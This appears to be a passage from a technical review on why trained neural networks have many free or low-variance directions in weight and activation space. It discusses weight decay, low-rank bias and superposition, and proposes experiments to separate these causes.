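They say one cause of the freedom is that gradient descent tends to settle where many directions are free, and they expect even more directions to be free on a subset of the data. They also suspect that the method works because large models have more weights than they need, and warn that a training algorithm that used weights more efficiently could remove the freedom.

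But much of this freedom doesn't require a special cause. Any direction that is free on the whole dataset is also free on every subset of it. And for a single input to a network with ten outputs, at most ten directions in weight space affect the outputs to first order, regardless of how many weights the network has or how it was trained. Both methods need a limited set of directions to serve many inputs, with only a few used on each input. Low-rank bias does not predict this, because a layer could use very few dimensions overall and still need all of them on every input. A layer could also use all its dimensions but need only a few at a time, as superposition with rarely active features would produce.

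### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Several studies described earlier change one pressure at a time, but few of them measure the activations of middle layers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models with different amounts of weight decay. Measuring the rank of those models' attention outputs would show whether decay contributes to the low rank that Wang and colleagues report. Kulkarni and colleagues varied the training settings of language models and found little change in the effective rank of the final embeddings, which suggests that the effect of decay on weights may not carry over to activations.

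Jacot provides the clearest measurement of middle layers, where a 13-layer network trained with weight decay on a rank-4 function used about four dimensions. Measuring the same network before training, and after training without decay, would show how much of this comes from the penalty and how much from the task and the starting weights. Huh and colleagues compared trained networks of different depths, but they measured embeddings. The comparison of Qwen3-8B on two kinds of text isolates the effect of input data on a trained model, but not the effect of its training data.

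For all these comparisons, a better measure than effective rank would be the number of directions whose variance is too small to affect the output beyond a stated tolerance. In the small networks of Matveev and colleagues, one could subtract the free directions that this count predicts from the total they measured. The remainder would be due to dependent Jacobians, synchronised neurons and other sources. Their networks were trained without weight decay, so a second set of runs with it would test its effect on both parts separately.
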